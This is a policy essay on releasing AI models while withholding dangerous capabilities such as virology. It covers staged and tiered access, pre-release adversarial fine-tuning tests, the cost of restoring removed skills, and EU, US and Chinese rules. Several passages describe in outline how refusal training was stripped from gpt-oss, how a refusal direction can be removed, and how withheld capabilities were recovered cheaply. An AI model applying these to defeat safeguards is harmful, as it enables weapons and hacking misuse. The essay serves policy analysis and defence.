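Thinking Machines favours publishing in stages. A release might begin with hosted access for a few users, widen to monitored public use and fine-tuning on the company's servers, and end with downloadable weights. The company would move to the next stage only when the evidence supported it, and might never reach the last one. Under this approach, withholding can be temporary as long as the weights stay secure during the early stages and defenders use the time well. Thinking Machines admits it hasn't yet settled what evidence should justify each step.

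The company also hopes that developers can separate dangerous skills from general ability, especially in biology, but it calls this an open question.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that a model's openness depend on its tested risk. Most models could remain public. For models above certain risk thresholds, only credentialed researchers could apply to download the weights, much as they do for medical data from UK Biobank. Other researchers could use the model in a closed environment without access to its weights. Safety institutes would help set the thresholds so that developers wouldn't decide alone.

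A modular model would suit this scheme, because the core and the virology module could belong to different tiers. But the scheme assumes that tests can show what a model could do after someone has altered it. It also assumes that nobody who downloads the restricted part will leak it, though somebody did leak Meta's LLaMA.

The most cautious position is to keep the most dangerous models closed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* lists this as a strong defence, and Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may never be safe to publish. If a group could cause many deaths with a restored virology model, a developer shouldn't publish a core that the group could restore for $100,000. This position assumes that a missing module returns too soon, or that nobody can say when it will return. Keeping a model closed still protects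 only as long as the weights don't leak and rivals don't publish an equivalent. It also denies everybody the whole model to withhold one skill.

### Testing a model as attackers would leave it

All four positions depend on knowing what people could do with a model after changing it. The most direct way to find out is for the developer to attack its own model before release.

Wallace and colleagues did this with gpt-oss. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a seven-figure computing budget, who could not build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused. It remained about as capable as before. They then trained it further on biology, with a web browser and several collections of questions. For one collection, another OpenAI model, o3, inserted errors into published laboratory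 protocols for gpt-oss to find. To improve its hacking, they trained it on 264 challenges from security competitions.

The biology training raised many scores, partly because the model had stopped refusing. The altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was also worse than human experts at finding what had gone wrong in an experiment. The hacking training achieved very little. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as using its time badly or stopping too soon, which more practice at hacking didn't fix. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High level, and these results contributed to its decision to publish gpt-oss.

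Models have improved a great deal since then, so the scores are weak evidence about current releases. The method is still useful, but it leaves out the attack that matters most for a missing module, which is training the model on the withheld material. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues did not train the model on the filtered documents, and they acknowledge that doing so might have produced further gains.

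Although gpt-oss was trained with reduced biology data, it performed about as well on biology as o4-mini, which was trained without that reduction. So the reduction apparently withheld very little. A developer that assumed otherwise would have overestimated its protection even before any attack.

Thinking Machines ran a narrower test on Inkling. It fine-tuned versions of the model to comply with harmful requests and found that they gave no help with weapons or hacking beyond what existing open models give. Removing refusals reveals suppressed capabilities, but it can't show how easily someone could teach the model a subject it had never learned. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release.

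Adversarial fine-tuning tests before release are still unusual. Casper and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported one.

### What a regulator could require

A regulator could require the developer of a modular model to disclose how hard the missing part is to restore. A disclosure might look like this, with invented figures:

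| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Withheld capability | Virology |
| Recovery cost | $90,000 for half of the lost performance, $300,000 for nine-tenths |
| Data needed | 20,000 papers, all public |
| Attack budget tested | $1 million, spread over six methods |
| Next test | In six months |
| Security of the module | Developer's servers only, with yearly outside inspection |

The recovery cost should be the lowest that testers found with any method. They would have to try rearranging the weights before fine-tuning, training the model on answers from the hosted model, and giving it the core documents to read. The amount of data should be listed separately because computing may be cheap while good texts are scarce. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers currently measure attacks in tokens, steps, computing or effort, so a regulator would first have to choose a common measure.

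How much a test result means depends on the attack budget. O'Brien and colleagues spent about $50 on their attack, while OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least $1 million. If a developer claims that its core will stop criminal groups with $250,000 to spend, a $50 test barely supports that claim. For a model that cost $100 million to train, a $1 million test would add only 1% to the cost.

A retesting date matters because recovering the withheld capability gets cheaper over time. If the cost halved every year, it would fall from $400,000 to $50,000 in three years. The developer can't recall the published core, but the results of a new test can give companies that sell synthetic DNA a reason to tighten their checks, and give the developer a reason not to rely on the same method for its next model.

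The security required for a withheld module should rise with the cost of recovering its capability by other means. If anyone can restore the capability by retraining the core for $100,000, guarding the module against a theft that would cost $1 million to carry out adds little protection. If the capability depends on unpublished laboratory data, theft may be the only affordable way to get it, and the module needs much stronger security.

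Developers might object that publishing these details would help attackers. Wallace and colleagues described their methods only in outline for this reason. The regulator could receive the full results and publish only the summary.

Developers also have a legal reason to avoid testing how easily a withheld capability can be recovered. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma explain in *Untangling AI Openness* that internal safety tests can give people who sue a company evidence of negligence. A developer that measured a low recovery cost and published the core anyway would have created such evidence. Nobel and colleagues suggest legal protection for the kinds of openness that make audits possible. A regulator could extend that protection to honest recovery tests, but it shouldn't excuse a developer that ignores the result.

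### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has the most developed rules on open-weight models. It exempts some open-source models from paperwork, but not those with "systemic risk" (European Commission, *General FAQ*). The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the weights from theft. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

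Developers can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Its safety chapter, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, lists data filtering as an example of a safeguard. It also requires safeguards to be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the developer distributes the model. A developer could therefore present a deleted module as a safeguard, but would have to show that fine-tuning doesn't easily undo the deletion, which seems the right condition.

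Otherwise, removing a capability does little to reduce a developer's duties under the rules. Deleting a module doesn't reduce the number of operations used in training, so the core stays above the threshold. The developer may argue that the core is less capable than the most advanced models, but a core that lacks only virology could match them at nearly everything else. The Code also relaxes some duties for a model that is at least as safe as an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must not score higher than the old one on either general ability or the dangerous skill, so a much better core would fail even if it knew less virology.

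The Code imposes several other duties similar to the disclosure described above. Testers must be as skilled as the people likely to misuse the model. Developers must update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. If that access included the model with its virology module switched on, evaluators could compare a restored core with the original, which outsiders normally can't do.

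The Code's security rules fit modular models less well. Developers must protect a model until they publish its parameters or securely delete them. They must plan for attackers that include a group equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. But the Code doesn't mention modules, and a developer might argue that publishing the core counts as publishing "the model". The Code also exempts any model less capable than one already public. Read literally, this could exempt a module with unique virology skills because some public model was better overall. A short amendment requiring developers to protect withheld modules in their own right could close both gaps.

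The Act may still apply to a module that is kept in-house. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) explains this for models that companies never release publicly.

The Act barely applies to someone who restores the module. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original compute is unknown, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ operations, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Maiwald and colleagues restored their largest protein model with at most 0.42% of its original compute, about one-eightieth of the one-third threshold. The rule uses compute as a sign of how much a model has changed. That is sensible for a company that fine-tunes a model on customer letters, but a small amount of training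 on virology could make a model far more dangerous than a large amount on poetry would.

Enforcement will also be difficult. In September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Such an order could only slow the spread of a core that had already been published. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The unit would probably have to rely on outside testers for large fine-tuning experiments.

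The recovery experiments also used models far below the EU's threshold for training compute. O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their filtered models with roughly 1/440 of that amount.

### California, New York and China

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and secure unreleased weights. The law counts later retraining towards the compute total, as Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) notes. Because of the revenue threshold, a hobbyist who restored a module would not have to publish a framework. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027 and requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

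Neither law bans open weights or reduces the duties of a developer that removes a capability. A developer can describe the removal in its framework, and California requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company said that its core contained no virology, and a test then restored that capability for $50, the state might have a case. Publishing the cost of restoring a removed capability would make such claims much easier to check.

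China's draft export controls of October 2026 cover 23 AI technologies. They exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. They would apply to restricted models that a company installs abroad, but not to use through a website or programming interface. A Chinese developer might therefore need a licence to send an encrypted hacking module to a foreign customer, but not to let the customer use it on servers in China. The draft does not explicitly credit developers for removing capabilities, but it proposes a ban on exporting technology that generates malicious software. A developer might remove such functions to avoid the ban, whether or not users could easily restore them.

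### Anti-circumvention law

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, passed in 1998, forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works and distributing tools designed mainly for that purpose. In 2000 a US court used it to bar the publication of DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs.

Someone who retrains a core probably doesn't break this law. The published file has no lock, and the person creates new weights from other texts without decrypting or disabling anything. In a 2004 case about printer cartridges, *Lexmark v. Static Control*, an appeals court held that a check inside a printer did not control access to the printer's program, because anyone who bought the printer could read the program directly. Anyone can read a published model's weights too. By the same reasoning, people who remove refusals probably don't break the law either, since refusal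 training limits what the model will write without restricting who can open the file.

The law fits an encrypted module much better, because a customer who extracted the key from a protected server would be decrypting the module without permission. But the developer would still have to show that the module is a copyrighted work. US copyright requires a human author, and courts have not settled whether weights that a training program calculates meet this requirement. The software that runs the module is easier to protect.

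Trade secret law may be more useful than copyright against theft. It can cover a module that the developer has kept confidential, whether or not copyright does. However, it allows independent development, so it could be used against someone who leaked the original module but not against someone who rebuilt it from public virology papers.

Congress could directly ban restoring certain capabilities. A ban on sharing the restored weights might face a First Amendment challenge, because US courts have treated some computer code as protected speech. Nobel and colleagues say it is unclear whether this protection extends to weights.

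### What a licence adds

A developer can use license terms to forbid users from restoring the missing capability or sharing a restored version. These terms give the developer grounds to sue and hosting sites a reason to remove copies. If copyright doesn't cover the weights, the developer has to rely on contract law, which may not bind someone who got the file from a third party and never accepted the terms.

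Licence terms that restrict use can be weak. Meta's licences prohibited military use of Llama, but people linked to the Chinese military allegedly used the model anyway, according to Özcan and colleagues.

A licence that forbids restoring the withheld capability might also disqualify the developer from the EU's open-source exemption. The exemption requires a licence that allows free use and modification, and Slaughter and May lists research-only terms and limits on the number of users among the restrictions that don't meet this requirement. A ban on teaching the model virology could well be another. This would matter mainly to developers of smaller models, because models with systemic risk don't get the exemption.

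### Costs for researchers and defenders

Restrictions on open weights also slow research that makes AI safer. Thinking Machines points out that researchers discovered how shallow refusal training is by working directly with open weights. They found, for example, that changing a single direction in a model's internal numbers could remove it. Defenders also fine-tune models. The team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition, fine-tuned one to find and repair software flaws.

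Supporters of withholding can reply that a modular release preserves most of these benefits. Researchers can still inspect the core model's internals, and companies can adapt it to their own work. People who need the withheld skill can apply for hosted access, and the developer can let vetted researchers fine-tune the full model on its servers.

This reply is good but incomplete. Vetting favours people at well-known institutions. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may need help finding flaws as much as a large security company does, but may have no employer to vouch for them. Hosted access also doesn't suit a laboratory that must keep its data private.

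A rule against restoring capabilities could do more harm if it also covered testing, because outsiders can check a developer's claim only by trying to restore what the developer removed. The EU's Code offers a useful model. Its signatories promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions, and normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

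Whether withholding a module does more good than harm depends on the subject. Attackers can already download capable hacking models, so withholding a hacking module may hinder law-abiding defenders more than criminals. In virology, the legitimate users are fewer and easier to identify, and the possible harm is greater. A regulator could reasonably require a high, well-tested recovery cost before a developer publishes a core without virology, and accept a much lower one for hacking once comparable open models exist.
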